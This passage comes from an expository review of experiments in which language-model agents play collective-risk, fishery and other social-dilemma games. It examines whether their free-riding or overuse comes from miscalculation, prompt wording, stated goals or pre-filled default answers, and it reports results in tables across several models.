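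Caution cannot explain a payment in two situations, one of which is when $p$ is zero. The players then keep their remaining money whether or not the pool is full, so each unit paid costs the payer one unit and helps nobody. A reputation is also worthless, since no player benefits if the others pay more.

The other is when the outcome is already settled. More money changes nothing once the pool has reached 120 or can no longer reach it. For example, the six players can add at most 24 units a round, so a pool of 20 units with four rounds left can reach only 116. Unless the catastrophe is certain, any further payment just reduces what the payer expects to keep. Unlike in the ordinary public goods game, a dominated choice in these two situations can't be an act of kindness.

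### Contributions at zero risk

Huynh and colleagues had six copies of a model play together at eleven levels of risk, with ten games at each level. The table gives the average number of units a player contributed per game.

| Model | No risk | 10% risk | 50% risk | 90% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 20.0 | 19.9 | 19.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 18.4 | 18.6 | 18.4 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
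| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 20.6 | 21.1 | 21.2 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 31.9 | 33.6 | 38.2 |
| Best for the group | 0 | 0 | 0 or 20 | 20 |

At zero risk, four of the five models paid about as much as they did at other risk levels, and every one of their players paid something. GPT-5.6 Luna paid nothing at zero risk, but it paid the full fair share at 10% and no more at 90%, so it reacted to whether there was a risk but not to its size. People react more strongly to the size of the risk. In the original human version of the game, according to Huynh and colleagues, groups reached the target half of the time at a risk of 90% and never at 10%.

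The models' insensitivity reduced their earnings. Averaged over the risk levels, Gemini lost 21% of what it could have earned, GPT-5.6 Luna 25%, Claude 26%, Qwen 57% and Grok 80%. A success rate would have hidden much of this loss, since Gemini and Grok both filled the pool in every game. Grok's groups reached 120 in about the seventh round on average, and each player then contributed another 13 units to the full pool.

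At zero risk, a player who was selfish, generous, cautious or trying to build a reputation would pay nothing, so the four models must have paid for some other reason. They may have misunderstood the payoffs. They may also have followed the wording of the prompt, which stressed the target and gave the players no goal of their own. A model that took filling the pool as its task would pay at every level of risk, even if it understood that this lost money.

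### Telling the models what they are playing for

To separate these two explanations, Huynh and colleagues changed the prompt in two steps. They first replaced loaded terms such as "climate account" and "disaster" with neutral ones. They then kept the neutral wording and added an opening paragraph describing a paid economics experiment in which only the player's own final cash payoff mattered.

| Model | No risk, original | No risk, neutral | No risk, goal stated | 10% risk, goal stated | 90% risk, goal stated |
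|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 18.0 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 19.9 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 18.1 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 39.8 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

When given a stated goal, Claude and Gemini almost stopped paying at zero risk. The paragraph stating the goal explained nothing about the payoffs, so these models could already work out that paying was pointless. Their earlier payments are therefore better described as an instruction-following artifact than as confusion. Grok's payments barely changed, either because it did not work out that paying cost it money or because the goal did not affect its choice. The test can't distinguish these explanations.

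At a 10% risk, Claude and Gemini kept paying the fair share even with the goal stated. Strong caution could explain this, since they no longer paid at zero risk. Only GPT-5.6 Luna moved from small payments at low risk to the fair share at high risk, as a player interested in average earnings should. Qwen paid less at every risk level than before, and its groups never reached the target. At a 90% risk, this was a costly mistake for a player who cares only about cash.

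The researchers tried only one version of the goal paragraph, which also introduced a paid experiment and told players that there were no right or wrong answers. Any of these elements could have contributed to the effect. They also didn't test a goal of maximising the group's earnings, which would be a useful comparison at zero risk because the group also does best when nobody pays. If a group goal reduced payments as much as the selfish one did, the models would seem to need an explicit objective of some kind. If they kept paying, the instruction to be selfish probably caused the original reduction.

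Deleting the two hints at an equal split did not reduce any model's payments. Qwen's rose from 18.4 to 34.7 units, and Grok's rose from 35.1 to 40, which was all it had. For these two models, the hints seem to have limited payments more than encouraged them.

### Correct answers and unchanged play

Huynh and colleagues also repeated part of the experiment while questioning one player in each group, in separate calls that did not affect the game. Eight questions were about the rules, such as the size of the target and the chance of a disaster. All 3,600 answers from the five models were correct, but the prompt contained the answers, so this shows only that the models could find them.

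A harder question asked whether the average payoff is higher from contributing 2 units every round and reaching the target or from contributing nothing and missing it. The right answer changes at the pivot. The questions covered risks of 10%, 50% and 90%.

| Model | Correct answers | Units paid at 10% risk | Units paid at 90% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 20.2 | 21.4 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 99% | 20.0 | 20.0 |
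| GPT-5.6 Luna | 84% | 20.0 | 19.6 |
| Qwen3-235B | 33% | 18.0 | 18.0 |
| Grok 4.20 | 46% | 32.8 | 34.4 |

(The payments are those of the player who answered the questions.)

Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna generally changed their answers with the risk but contributed the same amount regardless. Qwen always answered that contributing nothing was better, which is correct only at the lowest risk, yet it contributed 18 units in each game. So the models' contributions did not follow from their answers, whether those answers were right or wrong.

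A model may answer correctly and still have a reason to contribute. It may be very cautious, or it may have a goal other than average earnings, since these games used the original prompt, which stated no goal. Also, when asked for a move, models had to output only their decision. The question required a final line in a set format but did not forbid working beforehand, so some models may have calculated when answering but not when playing. Running the game with explicit permission to reason before each move would test this.

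The researchers did not ask the question at zero risk, where caution could not have explained a gap between a model's answer and its play. So it is unclear whether the models that kept paying at zero risk would have recognised that paying was pointless.

### Payments after the outcome is settled

When all six players are copies of the same model, it is hard to tell whether the model responds to its partners or does the same thing every time. Huynh and colleagues therefore placed a single model with five scripted partners. In some games the partners never paid, which put the target out of reach because one player can add at most 40 units. In others the partners paid 4 units every round and reached the target on their own. Paying nothing is best in both cases, but every model paid something in all 500 games.

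This is weak evidence of a mistake, because the models did not know that their partners followed a script. A sensible player might contribute for a few rounds to see what the others do. This explanation no longer applies once the outcome is settled, which usually happened after the sixth round.

| Model | Units paid before settlement, partners never pay | Before settlement, partners always pay 4 | After settlement, partners never pay | After settlement, partners always pay 4 |
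|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.7 | 14.2 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 13.6 | 10.9 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 8.5 | 4.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 17.8 | 12.3 | 12.1 | 8.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 19.6 | 16.7 | 11.1 | 16.2 |

Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna almost stopped paying once their payments could no longer make a difference, so they are not just repeating a fixed move. For every model except Grok, the type of partner explained 69–92% of the variation in payments, while the level of risk explained at most 5%, including its interaction with partner type. Risk would explain half of the variation for a player who always made the best response. These models seem to respond to what is happening in the pool without considering how much a full pool is worth.

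GPT-5.6 Luna comes closest to strategic free-riding. With partners who always contributed 4 units, it contributed only 4.5 units in the whole game. It also contributed less when its partners were generous real models, giving 10.5 units in groups with five Grok players, compared with 19.1 in groups with five players of another model. A selfish player who understands the game would contribute less when others will contribute enough, but a player who aims only to fill the pool could do the same.

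Qwen and Grok continued to pay after the outcome was settled. Huynh and colleagues caution that arithmetic errors may explain some of these payments, since the prompt listed every past contribution but not the running total. This is plausible when the partners pay 4, because the model has to add up dozens of numbers. It is less convincing when the partners never pay, because the pool then contains only the model's own money and the prompt showed how much the model had left. The model would still have to work out that the remaining rounds could not fill the pool. Arithmetic errors cannot explain the payments at zero risk, where the total makes no difference. Printing the running total in the prompt would be an easy way to measure how many of the late payments come from miscounting.

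The two models probably kept contributing for different reasons. Grok opened with 4 units in about half of its games with scripted partners and then mostly repeated its opening move, which explained 74% of the variation in its total contributions. Qwen reacted to its partners, contributing more beside those who never contributed (29.9 units) than beside those who contributed the fair share (18.1 units). It may have been trying to make up the shortfall, as Huang and colleagues thought GPT-3.5 was doing. Here a proper comparison supports the idea, but the extra contributions could not have filled the pool.

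Most of the five models are light versions of their developers' systems. The Qwen model has no thinking mode, and the Grok model is a non-reasoning variant. The five models' mistakes are therefore a poor guide to the strongest models of late 2026. They still matter to anyone who deploys cheap agents in large numbers, and a company might plausibly use any of the five that way.

Qwen made this kind of mistake in the last round, where it could easily pass for selfishness. When six copies played together, nearly all of them paid 2 units in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the tenth. The pool usually ended just short of the 120-unit target, which only two of 110 games reached. On its own, this could be the behaviour of a selfish player who expects everyone else to stop too. But Qwen did the same beside scripted partners who had paid 2 units in every earlier round, and the pool missed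 the target by exactly 2 units in 47 of 50 games. With those partners, a final payment of 2 would have left Qwen with 20 units for certain. By not paying, Qwen kept 22 units but risked losing them, which gave it an average of 19.8 units at a 10% risk and 2.2 at a 90% risk.

Qwen still tended to earn slightly more than its partners when it played alongside Claude, Gemini or GPT-5.6 Luna, because the player who pays less in a group keeps more. All-Gemini groups always reached the target, but when one Gemini player was replaced with Qwen, they reached it in only 11 of 30 games. Huynh and colleagues simulated a population of six agents where agents tended to copy higher earners, and Qwen became the most common type. At a 90% risk, groups selected this way reached the target 47% of the time, compared with 76% for models chosen at random. In a simulated population of 30, Gemini became the most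 common type at moderate and high risk. An evaluator who ranked agents by their earnings within a small group could easily mistake Qwen for a skilled free-rider, even though Qwen would have been better off paying.

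## Errors that look like selfishness

Qwen mistakenly withheld its last payment in the pool game, which looked like free-riding. But in the standard public goods game, mistakes tend to look generous, because the selfish choice is to give nothing and an error can only raise the contribution. For example, a player who picks a random number from 0 to 20 gives 10 tokens on average.

In games where cooperating means limiting how much you take, the cooperative choice is near the bottom of the range, so the same carelessness looks greedy. Suppose five players share 100 tons of fish and each may ask for any amount from 0 to 100 tons. If they choose at random, they ask for an average of 50 tons each, or 250 tons in total, which is two and a half times the available fish.

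These games also leave more room for error. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) explains that payoffs from a common resource depend on the stock left by earlier choices as well as on the current round. A player may know what a ton of fish is worth today but forget that, if left uncaught, it would have become two tons by next month.

### Sharing a lake

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation in which five copies of a language model share a renewable resource for up to 12 months. In the fishery scenario, they share a lake that holds at most 100 tons of fish. Each month, the agents privately choose their catches, see what the others caught and talk. The remaining fish then double, up to 100 tons. If the stock falls below 5 tons, it collapses permanently. The prompt gives each agent the goal of earning as much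 as possible over many months.

A full lake stays full if the five fishers leave 50 tons of fish in it, so each can take 10 tons a month. The table shows what happens if they all take the same amount every month until the fish run out.

| Monthly catch per fisher | Lake at start of month 2 | Lake at start of month 3 | Lake at start of month 4 | Each fisher's total for the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
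| 10 tons | 100 | 100 | 100 | 120 |
| 11 tons | 90 | 70 | 30 | 39 |
| 12 tons | 80 | 40 | 0 | 32 |
| 15 tons | 50 | 0 | 0 | 25 |
| 20 tons | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

An agent that sees 100 tons of fish and five fishers may take 20 tons as its fair share. The arithmetic is correct but ignores regrowth. If all five do this, the lake is empty after a month, even though nobody tried to get more than anyone else.

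Greed could also lead to overfishing. Once the group is catching 50 tons from a full lake, each extra ton a fisher takes removes two tons from next month's stock. If all five fishers share that loss equally, the fisher gains 1 ton and loses 0.4, which is the same incentive as in a public goods game with an MPCR of 0.4.

But emptying the lake is usually a poor plan even for a selfish fisher. If the other four take 10 tons each whatever happens, the overfisher bears the whole loss and does best by taking 10 tons until the last month. It has a better reason to take 20 tons immediately if it expects the others to empty the lake anyway, because it would later catch little of what it left.

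A catch of 20 tons could therefore come from a naive equal split, from greed combined with indifference to the future, or from distrust. An agent that wanted as much as possible at once could have asked for all 100 tons, so a request for exactly 20 slightly favors the equal split.

### GovSim's results and skill tests

Piatti and colleagues tested older models from five developers, with five runs in each of three scenarios. In the other two scenarios, shepherds shared a pasture and factory owners shared a river, with the same underlying numbers. The table shows how often the resource lasted all 12 months.

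| Model | Fishery | Pasture | Pollution | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 20% | 40% | 53% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 60% | 80% | 0% | 47% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 100% | 0% | 20% | 40% |
| Qwen-110B | 40% | 0% | 20% | 20% |
| GPT-4 | 20% | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| All others | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Most of the weaker models exhausted the resource in the first month, before the agents could talk, so failed negotiations cannot explain those collapses. Talking did matter for stronger models. When GPT-4o's agents could not communicate, the share of their catches above the sustainable limit rose from under 1% to 32% in the fishery, although the fish stock still lasted the full year.

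GPT-4-turbo preserved the lake in every run and the pasture in none, even though its choices had the same consequences in both scenarios. A stable preference for income would have produced similar results in both. Piatti and colleagues suggest that the pasture is harder because an agent has to track both sheep and grass. The change of story might also have changed the model's goals, but a difference in understanding is the simpler explanation.

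The researchers also gave the models four separate skill tests, each with 150 questions based on different stock sizes. The models had to predict next month's stock, work out the sustainable limit when told that everyone catches the same amount, work it out without that assumption, and choose a catch. The table gives five models' fishery results for every test except the third.

| Model | Predicts next stock | Works out the limit | Chooses a sustainable catch | Months survived | Months survived with the limit in the prompt |
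|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 74% | 97% | 53% | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| Llama-3-70B | 16% | 100% | 4% | 1.0 | 12.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 68% | 61% | 1% | 1.4 | 8.0 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 52% | 9% | 0% | 1.0 | 12.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 39% | 17% | 3% | 1.0 | 8.0 |

Across all models and scenarios, scores on each test accounted for 69 to 92% of the variation in survival. The test of choosing a catch predicted survival best, but its prompt was almost the same as the one for the first move of the game, so it hardly measures a separate skill. The other three tests are more informative. But stronger models tend to do better at everything, so we can't conclude from the correlations that better arithmetic improved survival.

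The last column comes from an experiment that changed the prompt. Moral philosophers have long suggested judging an action by what would happen if everybody did it, which psychologists call universalization. Piatti and colleagues added a sentence to each agent's memory giving the correct amount that everyone could take before the stock would shrink. Average survival across models and scenarios rose by four months.

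Claude 3 Haiku could rarely work out the limit, while Llama-3-70B always could when asked but almost never chose a catch within it. Both preserved the lake for the full year once the prompt stated the limit, so neither behaved like an agent determined to take as much as possible. Haiku probably didn't know the limit, and Llama-3-70B probably failed to use the limit it could calculate.

The added sentence gave the agents the arithmetic, but it also encouraged them to think about everyone's behaviour, and they may have read it as a recommended catch. The experiment cannot separate these effects, but another could, by stating the limit without mentioning the other agents or by stating a wrong limit to see whether the agents copy it. Even with the added sentence, Llama-3-70B still exhausted the pasture in the first month of every run.

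### Newer models in shared-resource games

Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, repeated the fishery experiment with some of the original models, and each passed or failed as it had before. Of the models they added, DeepSeek-V3 lasted the full year and caught 99.5% of the sustainable maximum. GPT-4o-mini made exactly the equal-split error, with every agent taking 20 tons and the lake empty after a month. When the prompt stated the limit, it lasted 12 months and caught the full sustainable amount.

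A GPT-4o-mini agent grouped with four DeepSeek-V3 agents overfished at first and cut back after the group talked. In one such group, the GPT-4o-mini agent said it had taken 20 tons to get ahead, but a DeepSeek-V3 agent had just suggested that motive to it. GPT-4o-mini also took 20 tons when grouped only with copies of itself, so its explanation may not be evidence of greed.

Cutting back later does not prove that an agent's first catch was a mistake. In the original study, Piatti and colleagues added a newcomer whose prompt told it to care only about money. In one run, this newcomer also reduced its catch after talking with the others.

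Curvo and colleagues also reversed the game. Agents shared a house and had to remove trash at a cost to themselves, with the same mathematics as the fishery. Nearly all the models succeeded, including Llama-2-13B and Qwen2.5-7B, which had emptied the lake in the first month. The researchers suggest that the models were trying harder to avoid a loss than to secure a gain. Another possible explanation is that the models made the same error in both games, dividing the whole stock equally, which empties a lake but cleans a house.

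The equal-split error still occurs in more recent models. In *Theory of Scene*, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran GovSim without communication on Qwen3.5-35B, an open-weight model released in 2026. With an ordinary reasoning prompt, the resource lasted an average of 3.2 of the 12 months across the three scenarios. It lasted 10.2 months with a longer prompt that had each agent first work out whether the work was already divided and whether the group had to share out the resource. Without the question about existing divisions, the resource lasted 7.0 months, and Yuan and colleagues report that the agents divided up the full stock instead of the sustainable harvest. The longer prompt also described the agents as a team, so it may have done more than clarify the situation.

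Yuan and colleagues also tested distrust, using three prompts that made agents predict what the others would do. They argue that agents harvested first because they expected others to harvest. Their results only partly support this, since one prompt shortened survival to 2.0 months but the other two lengthened it to 3.9 and 5.6.

In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) had four copies of the same model share an electricity reserve, testing GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Grok-4.3. Each agent had to maintain its own supply for 24 rounds and was not instructed to protect the reserve. Together, the four needed 11 kilowatt-hours from it each round. All three models preserved the reserve when it could replace that much. When it could replace at most 9.17, they drained it almost completely in 29 of 30 runs.

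An agent that asks every night for whatever it lacks, without looking ahead, would behave well when the resource is plentiful and ruin the reserve when it is scarce. Good behaviour when there is plenty is therefore weak evidence of restraint.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues also calculated what purely self-interested users would do. Users who value each round at 95% of the one before preserve the reserve, while those who value it at 90% drain the reserve about as badly as the models did. So self-interest could explain the depletion only if the agents put little weight on the future. The 90% figure is equivalent to expecting a 10% chance of the game ending after each round, or about ten rounds in total. The agents did not know how long the game would last, and one that guessed it would be this short could have drained the reserve rationally.

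More reasoning effort cut Gemini's average shortfall by more than three quarters but made no significant difference for GPT or Grok. The researchers conclude that they cannot tell short planning from a poor understanding of renewal or a failure to coordinate.

Over-use can also come from need. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) describes a version of GovSim in which each of the five agents needs 7 units a round and drops out permanently once its savings can no longer cover a shortfall. In the harshest setting, the lake's capacity falls until it can sustain a total catch of only 28 units, while the group needs 35. An agent that takes 7 units there is overfishing to stay in the game.

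### When returns come late

A public goods game can also make errors look selfish if contributions pay off only later. *The Curse of Rationality in Dynamic Public Goods Games* introduces a game in which groups must spend money before they see any return. Groups of Qwen2.5-7B agents drifted towards free-riding and stalled, while groups of Llama3-8B agents reached the profitable stage. The researchers attribute the difference to Qwen's stronger reasoning, and describe Llama as relying on vague altruistic intuitions.

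Planning only a few rounds ahead could have the same effect. Suppose four players must each pay 10 tokens a round for three rounds, after which each receives 8 tokens a round. Over ten rounds, a player pays 30 tokens and gets back 56. But a player who looks only six rounds ahead expects to pay 30 and get back 24, and so refuses to pay.

If a project fails unless all four players contribute, nobody can free-ride on it, and a selfish player who looks far enough ahead and trusts the others will contribute. Refusing would then suggest short-sighted planning or distrust. If three contributions are enough, the fourth player can gain by holding back, so a refusal could just as well be rational free-riding.

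Comparing Qwen with Llama cannot show that reasoning ability caused the difference, because the models also differ in developer and training. Other experiments give little reason to think Qwen2.5-7B is good at calculating its own interest. Its instruction-tuned version rarely got expected payoffs right in the audit by Pham and colleagues. In GovSim, Qwen2.5-7B emptied the lake in a month, which is a poor result even for a selfish agent.

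The altruistic reading of Llama is just as doubtful. When Piatti and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B in GovSim, it exhausted all three resources in the first month. A model that tends to pick large numbers will look generous if the game asks how much to contribute, but greedy if it asks how much to take.

Two further results are ambiguous. Outside incentives could be ineffective during the costly early stage. A rational free-rider should respond to a large enough reward, but these rewards may have been too small. Promises of specific amounts raised cooperation much more than vague slogans did, but they both reassure distrustful agents and do part of the planning for confused ones. Planning only a short way ahead explains Qwen's behaviour at least as well as rational free-riding does.

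### Separating greed from miscalculation

An experimenter can start by doing the arithmetic for the agent and listing next month's stock for every possible total catch. The list should cover more than one round, unlike the decision card that Pham and colleagues used. For the lake, the prompt could include the whole table of future stocks and yearly totals, without recommending a row. An agent that reads the table correctly and still takes 20 tons has not miscalculated the regrowth. It may be greedy and impatient, or it may expect the others to overfish.

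Next, researchers could make the agent plan further ahead by prompting it to write down its intended catch and the expected stock for each of the next 12 months before it chooses. This is more specific than asking for more reasoning, which helped only one of the three models in the electricity game. Researchers can also estimate how far ahead an agent plans by fitting statistical models to its choices.

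In *The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), seven models played four social dilemmas over 500 rounds. Showing the models a longer history reduced cooperation in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. Their written reasoning suggested that they were thinking less about the future, rather than becoming more suspicious.

Another control is to give one agent the whole lake. It can then take 50 tons a month indefinitely, with no rivals and nobody else to harm. If it still overfishes, the cause is probably bad planning or extreme impatience. If it preserves its own lake but overfishes a shared one, greed and distrust are more likely explanations. To rule out distrust, the experimenter could use scripted partners that always take 10 tons while the stock allows it, and tell the agent so in the prompt.

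With such partners, a patient selfish agent also takes 10 tons a month, so the experimenter needs a last month in which overfishing benefits the agent. Suppose the agent knows which month is the last, and the fish left after the final catch double once more before the five fishers share them equally. In that month, a selfish agent does best by taking all 60 tons that its partners leave. If it took 10 instead, it would end up with 30 tons, including its share of the remaining fish, and each partner would get 20 tons more. An agent that miscalculates will probably overfish in the first month, while a selfish agent that understands the game will wait until the last month to do so.

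## Goals, wording and pre-filled answers in the prompt

Giving an agent a table of future fish stocks, or asking it to plan twelve months ahead, also changes the wording of the prompt. The agent may then behave differently because of the new wording, even if it understands the game no better. People respond to wording too, but a language model depends on it more because it receives the payoffs, the history and the purpose of the exercise as text.

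In the extreme case, a model's choice is evidence of neither its understanding nor its preferences. Suppose the prompt for the four-player game ends by stating that a contribution of 10 tokens has already been entered. A model could reply "10" without considering the payoffs, and might have replied "0" if the prompt had entered a zero.

### Goals the prompt states or leaves out

Game tokens are worth nothing to a model, so either the prompt states a goal or the model must infer one. Stated goals often carry extra suggestions. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), models wrote strategies under one of three objectives: to maximise their final score, to do so as cooperatively as possible, or to do so with deception allowed. Even the first objective included an instruction to defend against attempts to reduce their score, which suggests a hostile opponent before play begins.

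An agent that free-rides because of its instructions is easy to mistake for one that is inclined to free-ride. Suppose two agents each give 0 of 20 tokens in a one-shot game, but one was told to earn as many tokens as possible and the other was told only the rules. The first agent has shown that it can find or remember the selfish optimum and follow an instruction, which is little evidence of its own leanings. The second agent's choice is better evidence of a selfish disposition, although that agent may simply have assumed that players in a game should try to win.

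The difference matters for deployment. An operator can change an agent's order, but an agent that free-rides without one may also do so in situations nobody thought to give instructions about. An evaluator can compare three versions of the prompt, as Long and Teplica's experiments with copies would allow:

| Told to maximise own payoff | Told to maximise group payoff | No goal | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|
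| Gives 0 | Gives 20 | Gives 0 | Follows goals, and acts selfishly without one |
| Gives 0 | Gives 20 | Gives 20 | Follows goals, and cooperates without one |
| Gives 0 | Gives 0 | Gives 0 | Ignores the goal, misses the group's gain or repeats a remembered answer |
| Gives 10 | Gives 10 | Gives 10 | Contributes by default or is confused |

A stated goal can still be incomplete. For example, "Maximise your points" does not specify a period. *SODE* reports that reasoning models in a repeated game often calculated the expected value of a single round and defected, which was a poor choice over the whole game. It also tested adding a reminder about the long horizon, with the payoffs unchanged. A model can calculate correctly and still free-ride because it assumed the goal covered only one round.

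Developers can also train a model to pursue an explicit goal. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, trained one version of GPT-4o on the choices of a purely selfish player and another on those of a player who also considers what would happen if everyone acted the same way. The models then set prices for two competing firms, under prompts that encouraged either collusion or competition. The wording of the prompt affected the prices set by all three models, but it affected the original model most and the moral version least.

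### Personas and framing

The prompt in *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) asked models to maximise their points over 100 rounds, but also described them as human, with limited ability to compute optimal strategies. A model that makes a poor move under this prompt may be playing that persona well rather than misunderstanding the game.

*Strategic behavior of large language models* (Lorè and Heydari, 2024) distinguishes a game's payoffs from the story around them, as researchers have long done. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested smaller changes. Two copies of a model played a ten-round prisoner's dilemma. In each round, both earned 3 points if they cooperated and 1 if they defected, while a lone defector earned 5 and its partner got nothing. Both had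 the persona of a strategic player who wants to maximise its payoff.

The researchers wrote this persona as a paragraph, a bullet list or a table. In separate comparisons, they varied how the prompt described the game and how it displayed the history. One description framed the choice in moral terms, as cooperating fairly or exploiting the other player. Another framed it in terms of risk, with cooperation as safer but vulnerable and defection as riskier but potentially more rewarding.

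The team's fuller analysis, *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026), reports the changes in cooperation in percentage points. Brackets mark changes that were not statistically significant.

| Change to the prompt | Claude Haiku 4.5 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona: paragraph to bullet list | −77.7 | −1.3 | −35.7 | −75.2 |
| Persona: paragraph to table | −14.3 | −7.7 | −36.0 | (−1.2) |
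| Game: standard to moralised | (+0.8) | +2.2 | (−9.0) | +19.3 |
| Game: standard to risk | +3.3 | −6.7 | (−7.5) | (+4.7) |
| History: largest difference between formats | (2.7) | (1.0) | (13.8) | 6.2 |

GPT-5.2 cooperated in 98% of rounds when its persona was written as a paragraph and in 23% when it was written as a bullet list. It also earned 1.48 fewer points a round with the bullet list. The persona had the same payoff-maximising goal in both cases, so the goal alone cannot explain either rate. An evaluator who had tried only the bullet list might well have called the model a free-rider.

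Writing the persona as a table made almost no difference when GPT-5.2 played a copy of itself, but it changed cooperation by 59 points on average against four scripted opponents. Ye and colleagues conclude that interaction between models can amplify or dampen the effect of wording. But the prompt also described the opponent differently, as a model with the same prompt framing in the first case and as a player following a fixed policy in the second. Even a selfish player may have reason to cooperate with a copy, so this difference could account for part of the result.

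The moralised description raised GPT-5.2's cooperation by 19 percentage points, which means the rate under the standard description was at most 81%. But the same model had cooperated 98% of the time with the paragraph persona and the same payoffs, so even the baseline seems to have depended on details of the setup.

The risk description is not a fair rewording, because defecting is never the riskier choice within a round. It earns more whatever the other player does. A model that changes its behaviour in response to the description may be reacting to false information.

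### Pre-filled answers

In *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action settings*, Montero-Porras, Abels and Lenaerts (2026) tested seven models on two one-shot games with pre-filled answers. The prompt gave no goal. It told each model that it was in a behavioural experiment and should make the choice it most preferred.

In the extraction game, four players each take 0 to 30 tokens from a shared resource. If they take $X$ tokens in total, each token is worth $2.3-0.025X$. The group earns the most when everyone takes about 11.5 tokens, while selfish players who all respond optimally to one another take about 18.4 each. In the contribution game, four players start with 50 tokens each and can each contribute up to 30. If they contribute at least 60 in total, each player keeps their whole private account. Otherwise, each keeps only a tenth of it.

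The pre-filled values in the extraction game were 0, 11, 18, 23, 26 and 30. Montero-Porras and colleagues chose 26 because no strategic benchmark recommends it, and they argue that a model that picks it can only be following the default. That claim is slightly too strong, since a selfish player who expects the other three to take 40 tokens in total should take exactly 26. But if all four players accept a pre-filled 26, the tokens have negative value and each player loses 7.8 points.

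The researchers could read the probability of each answer directly from the models, so they did not have to estimate it from repeated games. They measured the effect of a pre-filled value $d$ by its net pull:

$$\text{net pull} = P(d \text{ when pre-filled}) - P(d \text{ with nothing pre-filled})$$

Suppose a model picks 26 with a probability of 3% when nothing is pre-filled and 90% when 26 is pre-filled. The net pull of 26 is the difference, 0.87. If the same model picks 18 with a probability of 60% when nothing is pre-filled and 90% when 18 is pre-filled, the net pull of 18 is only 0.30. The model is equally likely to pick either answer when it is pre-filled, but pre-filling accounts for much more of the 90% for 26 than for 18.

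The prompts used four wordings to introduce the value. The table shows the average net pull in each game, and how likely four of the models were to pick 26 when it was pre-filled.

| Wording | Net pull, extraction | Net pull, contribution | GPT-5.1 picks 26 | GPT-5.4 picks 26 | Qwen3.5-9B picks 26 | Llama-3.3-70B picks 26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-selected, but the player can change it | 0.53 | 0.41 | 98% | 27% | 27% | 1% |
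| Pre-filled, and the player may keep it or choose another | 0.70 | 0.43 | 92% | 88% | 90% | 0% |
| Shown by default, but the player should select whatever it prefers | 0.42 | 0.15 | 97% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| The system suggests it, but the player should choose | 0.70 | 0.32 | 100% | 38% | 90% | 0% |

Inviting the model to choose whatever it preferred produced the lowest average pull in both games. This wording reduced the pull of cooperative values as well as harmful ones, so it did not simply make the models more careful about the resource. But GPT-5.1 still picked 26 almost every time, and GPT-5.4 picked it more often than under the first wording.

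A pre-filled zero in the contribution game can produce what looks like free-riding. Llama-3.3-70B ignored a pre-filled 26 in the extraction game, but in the contribution game the default had an average net pull of 0.97 under the first wording. The pull was roughly zero when the prompt told the model to select whatever it preferred. Gemma-4-31B followed defaults in the extraction game but never in the contribution game.

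On average, results differed more between models than between wordings in both the contribution and extraction games, although Montero-Porras and colleagues conclude that wording matters more than the model. In the contribution game, net pull ranged from 0.15 to 0.43 across wordings and from 0 to 0.63 across models. Testing one wording is still not enough to describe a model, because Qwen3.5-9B never chose 26 under one wording and chose it 90% of the time under another.

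Defaults also had more pull when they conflicted with a model's usual choice (0.58 on average in the extraction game, under the first wording) than when they matched it (0.25). Part of this gap is arithmetic, since a default can add at most 0.2 if the model already picks that value 80% of the time. The researchers also looked for each model's usual choice only among the values they pre-filled. They recorded 30 as GPT-5.4's usual choice, but its net pull of 0.95 means the model picked it at most 5% of the time without a pre-filled answer.

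People follow defaults too. In an earlier experiment with a similar extraction game, participants took an average of 14.4 tokens in the first round without a default, and 19.8 when the form was pre-filled with 23. They moved 63% of the way towards the default, compared with 59% for the models. When the form was pre-filled with 11, people moved 44% of the way, while the models went slightly past 11.

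The experiment covers only immediate answers, because the researchers switched off reasoning in the GPT models and told all the models to reply with only their choice. A model that calculates before answering might follow defaults less.

### Answers that the program misreads or replaces

The experimenter's software can also record a choice the model never made. Some models produce "20" as a "2" followed by a "0", and a program that stops after the first digit would record a contribution of 2. Montero-Porras and colleagues avoided this by counting a "2" only when the answer ended there.

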